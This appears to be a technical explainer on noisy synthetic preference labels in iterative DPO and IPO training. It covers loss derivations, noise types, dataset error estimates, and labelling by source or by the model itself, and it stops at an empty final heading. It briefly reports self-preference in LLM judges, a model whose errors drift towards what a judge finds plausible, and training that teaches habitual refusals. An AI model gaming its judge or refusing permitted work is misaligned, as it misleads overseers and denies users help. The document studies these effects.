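# Noisy synthetic preference labels in iterative preference optimisation, and how well DPO, IPO and related losses tolerate them

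## Preference pairs, the DPO and IPO losses, and training in rounds

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, whereas ordinary fine-tuning gives the model a single good answer to imitate. In the iterative form, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a second model or a fixed rule decides which are better, and training on those labels produces the model for the next round. These labels are called synthetic because no person assigns them. They are cheap, but some are wrong. How much a wrong label matters depends on the loss function, which determines how the label changes the model's weights, and on what carries over from one round to the next. The two basic losses are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

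### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled "chosen" (y_w, the winner) and the other "rejected" (y_l, the loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used both human and synthetic preference pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue, people had picked the better response. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier picked the response it rated more likely to be positive. The same classifier also defined success in that experiment, so none of its labels could be wrong, which is rarely the case when synthetic labels are used in practice.

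To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how labels relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model: every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A reward difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, a property that DPO depends on.

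Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. They then train the language model π by reinforcement learning to maximise

(average reward of π's responses) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of π from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from π, and it is zero only when the two models agree. The coefficient β controls how strongly π is penalised for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps π close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops π from collapsing onto a few high-reward responses.

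### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same optimum without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps.

Start with a single prompt, and drop x from the notation. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by reward:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the penalised objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy ("policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for the model that acts). Suppose that the reference model gives two responses equal probability and that their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1 the optimal policy prefers the better one by 73 to 27. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. In the limits, as Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan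 (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, note, β → 0 puts all probability on the best response and β → ∞ returns the reference model.

Next, solve the same equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so Z cancels. This leaves each response with an implicit reward of β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The current model would already be optimal if this were the reward being maximised.

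The last step puts the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximises the likelihood of the labels. Write the log-ratio margin of a pair as

h = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The DPO loss for that pair is −log σ(βh). A positive h means that the chosen response is more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model, although the rejected response may still be the more likely of the two. The loss does not fix either probability on its own, so both can fall while h rises, provided that the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

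Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as evaluator, DPO's output beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO. They hardly tuned β for that experiment, but tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in the film-review experiment.

### Near-certain preferences and the case for IPO

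Suppose a fraction p of the labels on one pair favour the first response. If nothing else constrains the model, the average DPO loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, that is, at h = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). With β = 0.1, this optimal margin is 13.9 for p = 0.8, 46 for p = 0.99 and infinite for p = 1.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) base their criticism of DPO on that last case. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy gives the loser zero probability however strong the KL penalty (β) is. This can happen even when the true preferences are uncertain. A response that people would prefer 80% of the time can easily win every comparison in a small sample. Three independent labels would all favour it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a pair with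 a single label, the normal case in language-model data, always looks unanimous. They argue that RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite values that would best fit the data. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Stopping training early limits the damage, as they acknowledge, but the stopping time then controls the strength of regularisation, which β is meant to control.

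The remedy proposed by Azar and colleagues starts from a general objective, which is to maximise the average of some increasing function Ψ of the probability of winning, q, minus the KL penalty with coefficient τ. Choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) recovers RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but this function grows without bound as q approaches 1. Identity Preference Optimization is named after the identity function it uses instead, Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1. The optimal margin between two responses then equals the difference in their average winning probabilities divided by τ, so it is always finite.

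To turn this into a loss on labelled pairs, they count each pair twice. Read as "y_w beats y_l", it pulls h towards 1/τ; read as "y_l does not beat y_w", it pulls h towards 0. The average of (h − 1/τ)² and h² is, up to a constant,

(h − 1/(2τ))²,

which is the IPO loss. IPO is therefore a regression: it drives the margin towards a fixed target and no further. The simplest case in the paper confirms the target. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a first response that always wins, the optimal policy gives that response probability σ(1/(2τ)), so the margin is exactly 1/(2τ). That probability is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10, where DPO would go to 1 in all three cases.

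Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three actions, a, b and c, on the labels a over b, b over c and a over c, for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. IPO cannot meet its three equal target margins at once, because the a–c margin is the sum of the other two, so it reaches a least-squares compromise. A hand calculation at τ = 1 gives margins of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and a probability of about 0.45 for a. These experiments establish the mechanism in a case where the answer can be computed, but they involve no language model, and the paper leaves testing one to future work.

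Because IPO's target is finite, a model can also reach it while still giving the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the IPO loss so that the target for the model's log-ratio, log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)), is the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ). Reference models sometimes give the rejected response a much higher probability. If the reference log-ratio is −8 and τ = 0.1, the target is −3, so a model with zero IPO loss is still about twenty times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one.

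### The two gradients

Both losses depend on the model only through h, and the reference model is frozen. For a given pair, the gradient of each loss with respect to the weights is therefore its derivative in h times the same vector, ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l). The DPO and IPO gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions, and otherwise differ only in magnitude.

For DPO the derivative is −βσ(−βh). It is always negative, so gradient descent always raises h. Its size, βσ(−βh), is the pair's weight and lies between 0 and β. The weight is close to β when the implicit reward of the response labelled as rejected is much higher than that of the preferred one, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

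For IPO, the derivative is 2(h − 1/(2τ)), twice the difference between h and its target. It is unbounded in both directions and changes sign at the target, so gradient descent lowers h once h exceeds the target.

The table gives both derivatives for one pair at three margins, first with β = τ = 0.1 (IPO target 5) and then with β = τ = 1 (IPO target 0.5).

| β and τ | h | DPO: −βσ(−βh) | IPO: 2(h − 1/(2τ)) |
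|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2 | −0.055 | −14 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.050 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.045 | −6 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.881 | −5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.500 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.119 | +3 |

The two columns can be compared in shape but not in raw size, since multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 is an implicit reward difference of only 0.2, so DPO treats the three cases almost alike. Its weight changes much only when margins reach the tens. At h = −30 the weight is 0.095, near its ceiling, and at h = 30 it is 0.005. IPO's derivative is −70 at h = −30 and +50 at h = 30. For a pair far on the wrong side of its label, the gradient therefore grows in proportion to distance under IPO, while its weight under DPO levels off at β.

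### How papers write the IPO loss

The IPO formula varies from paper to paper, and some versions contain errors. In the preprint by Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), the loss is (h − 1/(2τ))², the form above. The published version multiplies this by τ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives (βh − 1/2)², which is the preprint's loss multiplied by β², with β in the role of τ. All three have the same minimum, but their gradients differ in scale. At h = 0 and a coefficient of 0.1, the derivatives are −10, −1 and −0.1. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients, largely cancels this difference, but it matters again when someone adds a second term to the loss or reuses a learning rate from another paper.

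Other discrepancies change the meaning. *Cal-DPO* (2024) prints the target as "1/2β", which could be read as β/2. At β = 0.1, that reading gives 0.05 instead of the correct 5. In an appendix of *C2-DPO* (2025), the last step of the derivation changes (βh − 1/2)² to (h − 1/2)², which matches IPO only at τ = 1. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) restates the single-pair loss with the rejected response's reference probability in the chosen response's denominator. The paper's own losses for groups of responses, mDPO and mIPO, have the correct denominators.

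Papers also differ in their notation. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives the same IPO gradient but uses η for the regularisation strength τ. From here on, η means only the flip rate, the probability that a label is the reverse of the correct one, which Chowdhury and colleagues write as ε. They also define the implicit reward without the factor β, but here it always includes β. IPO always means the identity loss, not iterative preference optimisation.

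### One round of training

*Iterative reasoning preference optimization*, by Pang, Yuan and colleagues, gives a clear example of a full training round for questions with known answers. M_t denotes the current model.

1. **Sample.** M_t writes N responses to every training question, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. **Label.** A rule compares each final answer with the answer in the dataset and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning.
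3. **Pair.** The procedure splits the responses to each question into correct and incorrect ones and steps through both sets together, pairing a correct response with an incorrect one until it has K pairs. If one set runs out, it starts that set again. A question on which every response is correct, or every response wrong, yields no pair.
4. **Train.** A copy of M_t learns from these pairs, with M_t itself as the frozen reference model. The loss is DPO plus a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, which counteracts DPO's indifference to whether that probability falls.
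5. **Replace.** The result, M_{t+1}, becomes the current model, and the next round starts from step 1.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over the rounds before it levelled off. For tasks without an answer key, step 2 replaces the rule with a judge, which is a model that scores or compares the responses.

In the next round, M_{t+1} writes the new responses, supplies the starting weights and serves as the new reference model. Because the starting weights and the reference are identical, every margin starts at h = 0, even for a pair that the previous round had already learned. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If the same reward r governed every round and the plain DPO loss reached its optimum each time, the model after T rounds would be the original model reweighted by exp(Tr/β),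 exactly as if one round had used β/T. Four rounds at β = 0.1 would let the model move as far from the original as one round at β = 0.025. A developer who wants to limit the total can keep the first model as the reference throughout, but margins in later rounds then no longer start at zero.

The remaining parts vary between methods. Pang and colleagues keep the questions and the answer key fixed and train each new model only on the latest pairs, so an old label affects later training only through the model's weights. Others pool pairs from several rounds, so later models also train on the old labels directly. The Self-Rewarding scheme of Yuan and colleagues, which Pang and colleagues describe as closely related to their own, adds new prompts each round and has the model judge its own responses, so the judge changes along with the model.

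## What it means for a preference label to be wrong

The training procedures described so far treat every label as correct. Calling a label wrong requires a definition of the correct label. Papers on noisy preference data use "noise" for four things that differ in what the correct label would be: a genuine split of opinion, a random flip, a flip whose probability depends on the pair, and a systematic bias.

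### Four kinds of noise on one pair

Suppose two responses to the prompt "How do I descale a kettle?" give the same method. Response A takes three sentences, and response B takes a page, with background on limescale. Suppose also that 60% of the people who ask this question prefer A and 40% prefer B.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If a rater from the 40% picks B, the dataset records B as chosen and A as rejected, and this label is correct because it reports the rater's real preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this preference ambiguity and lists it separately from label noise. Its example is a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such disagreement, since a reward difference of about 0.4 in A's favour gives A a 60% chance of winning. A dataset can therefore hold many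 labels that go against the majority and still have a flip rate η of zero.

A random flip reverses the rater's choice for a reason unrelated to the responses, such as a slip of the mouse or a bug that swaps two columns. Experimenters often introduce these flips on purpose. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair independently with probability η, at rates from 0 to 30%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this random symmetric noise. It notes that separate error rates for "first response better" and "second response better" would add nothing, since the order in which a dataset lists two responses is arbitrary.

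Real labelling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model labelling as a sincere choice followed by a possible flip, with a probability that varies from pair to pair. They predict this probability from the length of the responses, how improbable the text is under the language model, and the gap between the implicit rewards, on the reasoning that long or convoluted text is harder to judge. These features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so in this model a rater tired by page-long answers is as likely to flip towards the shorter response as towards the longer one.

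A systematic bias pushes labels in a particular direction. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad et al., 2025) models it as a mixture in which most labels follow the target preference and a fraction ε follows another rule, such as "the longer response wins". Suppose the target preference favours A with probability 0.6 and ε is 0.3. If the other rule always picks B, the share of labels for A falls to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42, so most labels favour the response that most people do not want. If A were the longer response, its share would rise to 0.72, and the labels would exaggerate a real preference. The paper studies biases involving length and harmfulness; another example is a judge model that favours its own writing.

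### The observed preference under random flips

Let p be the probability that a sincere rater prefers A, and p̃ the probability that the recorded label favours A. The label can favour A in two ways. Either the rater chose A and no flip occurred, with probability p(1 − η), or the rater chose B and a flip occurred, with probability (1 − p)η. Adding the two gives

p̃ = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = p + (1 − 2p)η.

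For the kettle pair with η = 0.3, this is 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. Liang and colleagues derive the same expression and prove that a model that minimises the DPO loss reproduces p̃ rather than p.

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½).

Flips shrink A's lead over an even split by the factor 1 − 2η, here from 10 percentage points to 4. They don't change which response is ahead while η is below 0.5. At η = 0.5 each label is a fair coin toss, and above that the less preferred response comes out ahead. Flipping labels at rate η has the same effect on p̃ as replacing a share 2η of them with fair coin tosses, so a flip rate of 30% is equivalent to randomising 60% of the labels.

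A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The share of n independent labels favouring A varies around p̃ with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. The lead equals two standard deviations when n = 1/(p̃ − ½)², which is 100 labels without flips and 625 with η = 0.3. Flips multiply the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. With only five labels, the majority favours A 68% of the time without flips and 57% of the time with η = 0.3. A single label at that flip rate favours A 54% of the time.

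Preference labels alone can't distinguish disagreement from error. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour response A, opinion may be split 70:30 with no labelling errors, or everyone may prefer A with 30% of the labels flipped. Both cases give the same observed preference rate, p̃ = 0.7, and collecting more labels doesn't help to tell them apart. That requires outside knowledge, such as a known error rate, an answer key or the chance to ask the same rater again.

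### What repeated labelling can and cannot remove

Suppose a developer collects a very large number of independent labels for the kettle pair. The table shows the share favouring A in each case, using 0.45 as an example of a high flip rate on a hard pair.

| What affects the labels | Share favouring A | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Split of opinion only | 0.60 | A |
| Random flips, η = 0.3 | 0.54 | A |
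| Flip rate of 0.45 on this pair | 0.51 | A, barely |
| 30% of labels favour the longer response | 0.42 | B |

With random flips, the majority label converges to the right response as more labels are collected, and someone who knows the flip rate η can recover p as (p̃ − η)/(1 − 2η). When the rate depends on the pair, the same holds for any pair whose own rate is below one half, but the number of extra labels needed varies widely between pairs. If three quarters of the pairs have a rate of 2% and the rest have 42%, the average is 12%. The pairs with the lower rate then need 1.1 times as many labels as they would without flips, and those with the higher rate need 39 times as many.

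Collecting more labels does not correct the length bias; it only makes the developer more certain that B is better. The bias can't be identified from the labels alone, so Afzali and colleagues assume a small additional dataset for each bias they want to correct. Repeated labels also need to be independent to add information. If a judge model always gives the same verdict on the same input, asking it five times produces five copies of one label.

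Human inconsistency does not reliably average out either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In the two datasets they examined, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so the formula above, which would cover random answers, does not cover it. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

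### Published error rates

A measured error rate depends on which label counts as correct. If the correct label is the rater's sincere choice, the kettle pair has no errors until something flips a label. If it is the response that most people prefer, 40% of the labels on that pair are wrong even when every label records the rater's sincere choice. Papers do not always separate these definitions. Liang and colleagues draw clean labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities when they derive p̃, but a later theorem assumes that every clean label favours the response more likely to be preferred.

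Some tasks have an independent standard for checking labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels for simulated robot-hand tasks with the tasks' known reward function, and reports that 60% of labels contradict the reward in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper attributes this to noisy annotation, but random guessing would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. Unless the sample is small, the raters were probably judging something other than what the reward measures.

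Language-model data usually has no such standard, so researchers use another model to find the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding mislabelled examples, on five public datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scores both responses in every pair with a reward model and counts how often the chosen one scores higher. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies.

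| Dataset | Labels from | Flagged by Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | Rejected response scores higher (Djuhera and colleagues) | Judge finds the label wrong, random pairs (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% | – | – |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% | 20–30% | – |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% | 20–30% | – |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% | – | 14.9% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% | – | – |

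Wherever two of the methods cover the same dataset, their figures differ by a factor of at least 2.6. Older papers tend to cite noise rates of 20–40%. Liang and colleagues cite seven sources for this range, covering both human and AI labellers, and define the noise as "incorrect or ambiguous preferences". That definition includes genuine differences of opinion, so the range is not an estimate of η.

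### Why a flagged label may be right

Cleanlab implements confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning* for classification tasks such as sorting images. A classifier estimates the probability of each class for every example after training on other examples. Each class's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives that class across the examples labelled with it. An example counts as mislabelled if its predicted probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

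The method assumes that every example has one true label and that the chance of an error depends only on that label. Preference data can violate both assumptions. Suppose that raters split 60:40 on every pair in a dataset, that the first response is the favourite in half of the pairs, that no rater ever errs, and that the classifier predicts the exact probabilities. The threshold for each class is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. When a label records the minority preference, the predicted probability of the other response is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the rule flags 40% of a dataset that contains no errors. Pan and colleagues themselves argue that errors in preference data depend on the individual example, which would violate the second assumption.

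Their two highest figures, 39% and 48%, may also be high largely because each response was judged without the one it was compared with. Pan and colleagues model the reward of single responses, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Song and colleagues report. Each pair apparently became two examples, one labelled good and the other bad. But "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so a poor reply that beat a worse one would be labelled good, and a classifier given one reply at a time lacks the comparison that explains the label. The flagged share is low in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, which all have scores for individual responses, whereas HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. The two figures are therefore weak evidence that two labels in five are wrong.

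The reward-model check by Djuhera and colleagues does keep the comparison, but it mixes the reward model's errors with those of the labels. If the reward model errs on a fraction a of pairs, independently of the label errors, it disagrees with the labels on a fraction a + η − 2aη, the same formula as for p̃. A disagreement of 25% implies a flip rate of 19% if the reward model errs on 10% of pairs, 8% if it errs on 20%, and zero if it errs on 25%. Independence is also doubtful, and any bias that the reward model shares with the labels hides label errors. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some mismatches come from nearly identical responses, where either order is arbitrary. They found better agreement on a dataset of code, where a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse response easier to spot.

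Song and colleagues tested how often the labels their filter flags are wrong. The filter looks for pairs whose labels conflict with those on similar prompts, by measuring how much a model's probability for the recorded choice changes when the model first sees a neighbouring example. They flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs in HH-RLHF, about 5% of the training set, and had the judge compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. The judge found the flagged pair's own label at fault in 32.4% of cases, against 14.9% for pairs picked at random, so it did not fault about two thirds of the flagged labels.

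The 14.9% figure is the opinion of one judge, Gemini. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise on the test set with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and any two of the three judges agreed on 60–68% of the pairs. Gemini reported 191 errors, at least two judges agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38, so the number of errors varies fivefold depending on how much agreement is required. Training provides some evidence that Gemini's verdicts reflect a real difference between pairs. A model trained with DPO on the whole dataset ranked 71% of clean pairs as labelled, but only 41% of those Gemini had marked as errors. This shows that the marked labels go against the pattern in the rest of the data, but labels that reflect a sincere minority preference would do so too.

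The uncertainty also affects experiments that add artificial flips, because most of them start from these same datasets and treat the existing labels as correct. If 6% of the labels are already flipped, flipping a random 20% of them brings the total to 23.6%. If 25% are already flipped, the total is 35%. The "0% noise" condition in such experiments still includes any flips that were already in the dataset.

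## How labels produced by earlier models go wrong

In iterative training, label errors come from the rule that replaces the human rater, and they concentrate on the pairs that the rule handles badly. Experimenters who add artificial flips, by contrast, spread them at random over the pairs. Developers mostly use one of four rules. They label by source, always preferring text from the supposedly better writer; they have the model judge its own responses; they reuse the implicit reward from the previous round; or they check final answers against a key.

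### Labelling by source

Labelling by source ignores what the responses contain. The developer marks as chosen whichever response came from the stronger model (for instance, one with 70 billion parameters rather than 8 billion), from the later round of training, or from a person. For example, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method, always marks the human-written answer from a dataset as chosen and the current model's answer as rejected.

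A source that is better on average still loses some comparisons. Suppose that the quality of each source's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and that the better source's mean is higher by d. If one response comes from each source, the difference in quality has mean d and standard deviation √2σ_q. The label is wrong whenever that difference is negative, which happens with probability

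η = Φ(−d/(√2σ_q)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The error rate also depends on how much the two responses differ in quality. If they differ by g, then under the same assumptions the better source's response is exp(gd/σ_q²) times as likely to be the better one as the worse one. The label is therefore wrong with probability σ(−gd/σ_q²), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with quality times d/σ_q² as the reward.

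| Gap between the sources, d | Wrong labels, all pairs | Pairs that differ by 0.5σ_q | Pairs that differ by 2σ_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ_q | 8% | 27% | 2% |
| σ_q | 24% | 38% | 12% |
| 0.5σ_q | 36% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.2σ_q | 44% | 48% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the sources are far apart in quality, most errors fall on near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm, but when the sources are close, even pairs with an obvious winner get almost random labels. Successive models tend to converge in quality as training levels off, so a rule that always favours the later model becomes less reliable each round. When the gap d is small, 1 − 2η is about 0.56d/σ_q. Halving the gap therefore halves the labels' average advantage over random labelling and quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it.

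In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people compared responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 instructions and preferred the larger model's response 63% of the time. Always choosing the 70B response would have contradicted them on 37% of pairs, which corresponds to a d of about 0.47σ_q and gives an idea of realistic values. Raters' mistakes push this figure towards 50%, so they may account for some of the 37%, but the rule would still have been wrong on a large share of pairs, even though the two models differ greatly in size.

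In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (DNPO), Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN's assumption that human text is always better than generated text. They ran SPIN on Zephyr-7B and had GPT-4o-mini score each response from 0 to 100. In every round, about 30% of the generated responses scored at least as high as the human text that SPIN ranks above them. They treat this as 30% preference noise, but the figure includes ties, for which neither label is wrong. The "human" text also came from UltraChat, which the paper's own review of earlier work lists as generated by language models. So the experiment shows that one model's text often scores at least as high as another's, but it provides little evidence about text that people wrote.

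An example in the paper shows why such errors are partly systematic. The prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. UltraChat's answer is that it cannot buy or review clothes, while Zephyr describes a blue blouse in detail. SPIN labels this refusal and every other refusal in the dataset as chosen, so the model can learn to refuse habitually. It can also learn any other trait that separates UltraChat's responses from Zephyr's, whether or not that trait makes a response better. It is debatable whether the label in this example is wrong, because Zephyr invented the blouse. The scoring instructions for GPT-4o-mini list relevance, clarity, accuracy and completeness as criteria but do not cover made-up experiences.

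The same experiment is also relevant to the rule of always labelling the later model's response as chosen. The log-probabilities of the model's responses had nearly identical distributions from one SPIN round to the next. The average score GPT-4o-mini gave the responses fell from 82.7 to 79.2 over the rounds, and the model's average on six benchmarks fell from 0.596 to 0.586 over the first three. If quality really fell, d was negative, and this rule would have given the wrong label more than half the time.

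DNPO labels pairs by judged quality instead of by source. GPT-4o-mini scores both responses and the higher-scoring one is labelled as preferred, with ties going to the dataset's text. Zephyr's benchmark average rose from 0.587 to 0.612 under the full method, but ended near its starting value under SPIN. Relabelling helped most in the round when generated text most often scored higher than the dataset's text, as one would expect if wrong labels were part of the problem.

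The "noise" in DNPO's name is random variation, of trainable size, that the method adds to the reference model's scores for the tokens of the rejected response. It is meant to shrink margins and keep gradients large, and it doesn't change any labels. The paper's reason for adding it is that pairs begin each round with a large margin and hence a small loss. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own loss function, under which every margin starts at zero.

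### The model as its own judge

In self-rewarding training, the model generates several responses to a prompt and then follows an instruction to grade each one. The response with the highest grade becomes the chosen one. The method works for any task and needs no second model, but *Semantic Voting* (2025) lists three weaknesses: the model may favour its own text, small models judge badly, and written explanations for the grades take a lot of computation.

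Poor judgement alone can produce high error rates. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The models picked the wrong response in 37–49% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A larger model then rewrote the wrong responses to exploit particular biases, such as a preference for novel information, and the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. On a harder set built in this way, four of five stronger models did no better than chance. Labels this noisy would be almost useless for training, but these pairs are much harder than typical ones. Lai and colleagues also trained on pairs built from the biases they had found, but they did so to make the judges less biased and did not study what biased labels do to a model.

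Self-preference is harder to measure than ordinary error, because a good model that picks its own response may be right. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its own responses against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. Llama gave Qwen's responses 50.0%, which suggests a self-preference of 2.3 points. But the panel gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so compared with the panel, Qwen underrated them by 2.2 points.

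The panel's verdicts agreed with human ones on only 74% of a sample of 100 pairs. A weak judge can also appear to favour its own responses when it is only guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated its own responses by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version, which Chen and colleagues interpret as greater self-preference in small models. But random verdicts would give any response a 50% win rate, so if the 0.5B model's responses should have won 8.3% of the time, guessing alone would produce the whole 41.7 points.

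Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the responses of 20 other models to 100 tasks, and the study kept pairs whose average grades differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against similarly graded responses from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The study measured self-preference as how often a model picked its own response in both orders, minus how often it picked a designated response in both orders when other models had written the pair. The subtraction removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, if they affect both kinds of pair equally.

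Eight models favoured their own responses, by up to 31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, and nine disfavoured them, by up to 23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for the other three were not significant. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, picked the designated response in both orders only 0.7% of the time, so its choices seem to have depended almost entirely on position. The two graders also differed by 0.54 points on average for the same response, more than twice the permitted gap, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally favour their own text.

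*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests self-preference without written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then graded all the selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average grades. The difference was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the study adjusted for each judge's strictness and each selector's quality, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same grades. Labels had a much larger effect. Judges graded selections about 0.4 points higher on average when they were labelled "your own selection" rather than "another language model", whoever had made them. Because the task involved no writing, these results cannot rule out a preference for one's own writing style. However, Chae and colleagues cite work by Roytburg and others that attributes almost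 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, which fits the coin-toss explanation.

None of these three studies of self-preference trained a model on the judges' verdicts. They also compare a model's responses with those of other models, whereas in self-rewarding training both responses in a pair come from the same model. A fixed bonus for the model's own text would raise both grades equally and leave the label unchanged. It would change labels only if the pool also contained text from another source, as when a judge compares generated responses with a dataset's answers.

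Some researchers attribute self-preference to a bias towards text to which the judge assigns high probability. Such a judge would favour the most typical of a model's own responses, and training on its labels would narrow the range of what the model writes.

There is less direct evidence from training. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and others for the claim that self-rewarding loops amplify self-preference. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examines self-play training against a judge that has no reference answer. It describes a model whose errors shift towards whatever the judge rates as plausible, and reports that asking the judge to work out the answer from scratch does not remove these errors.

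### The previous round's implicit reward

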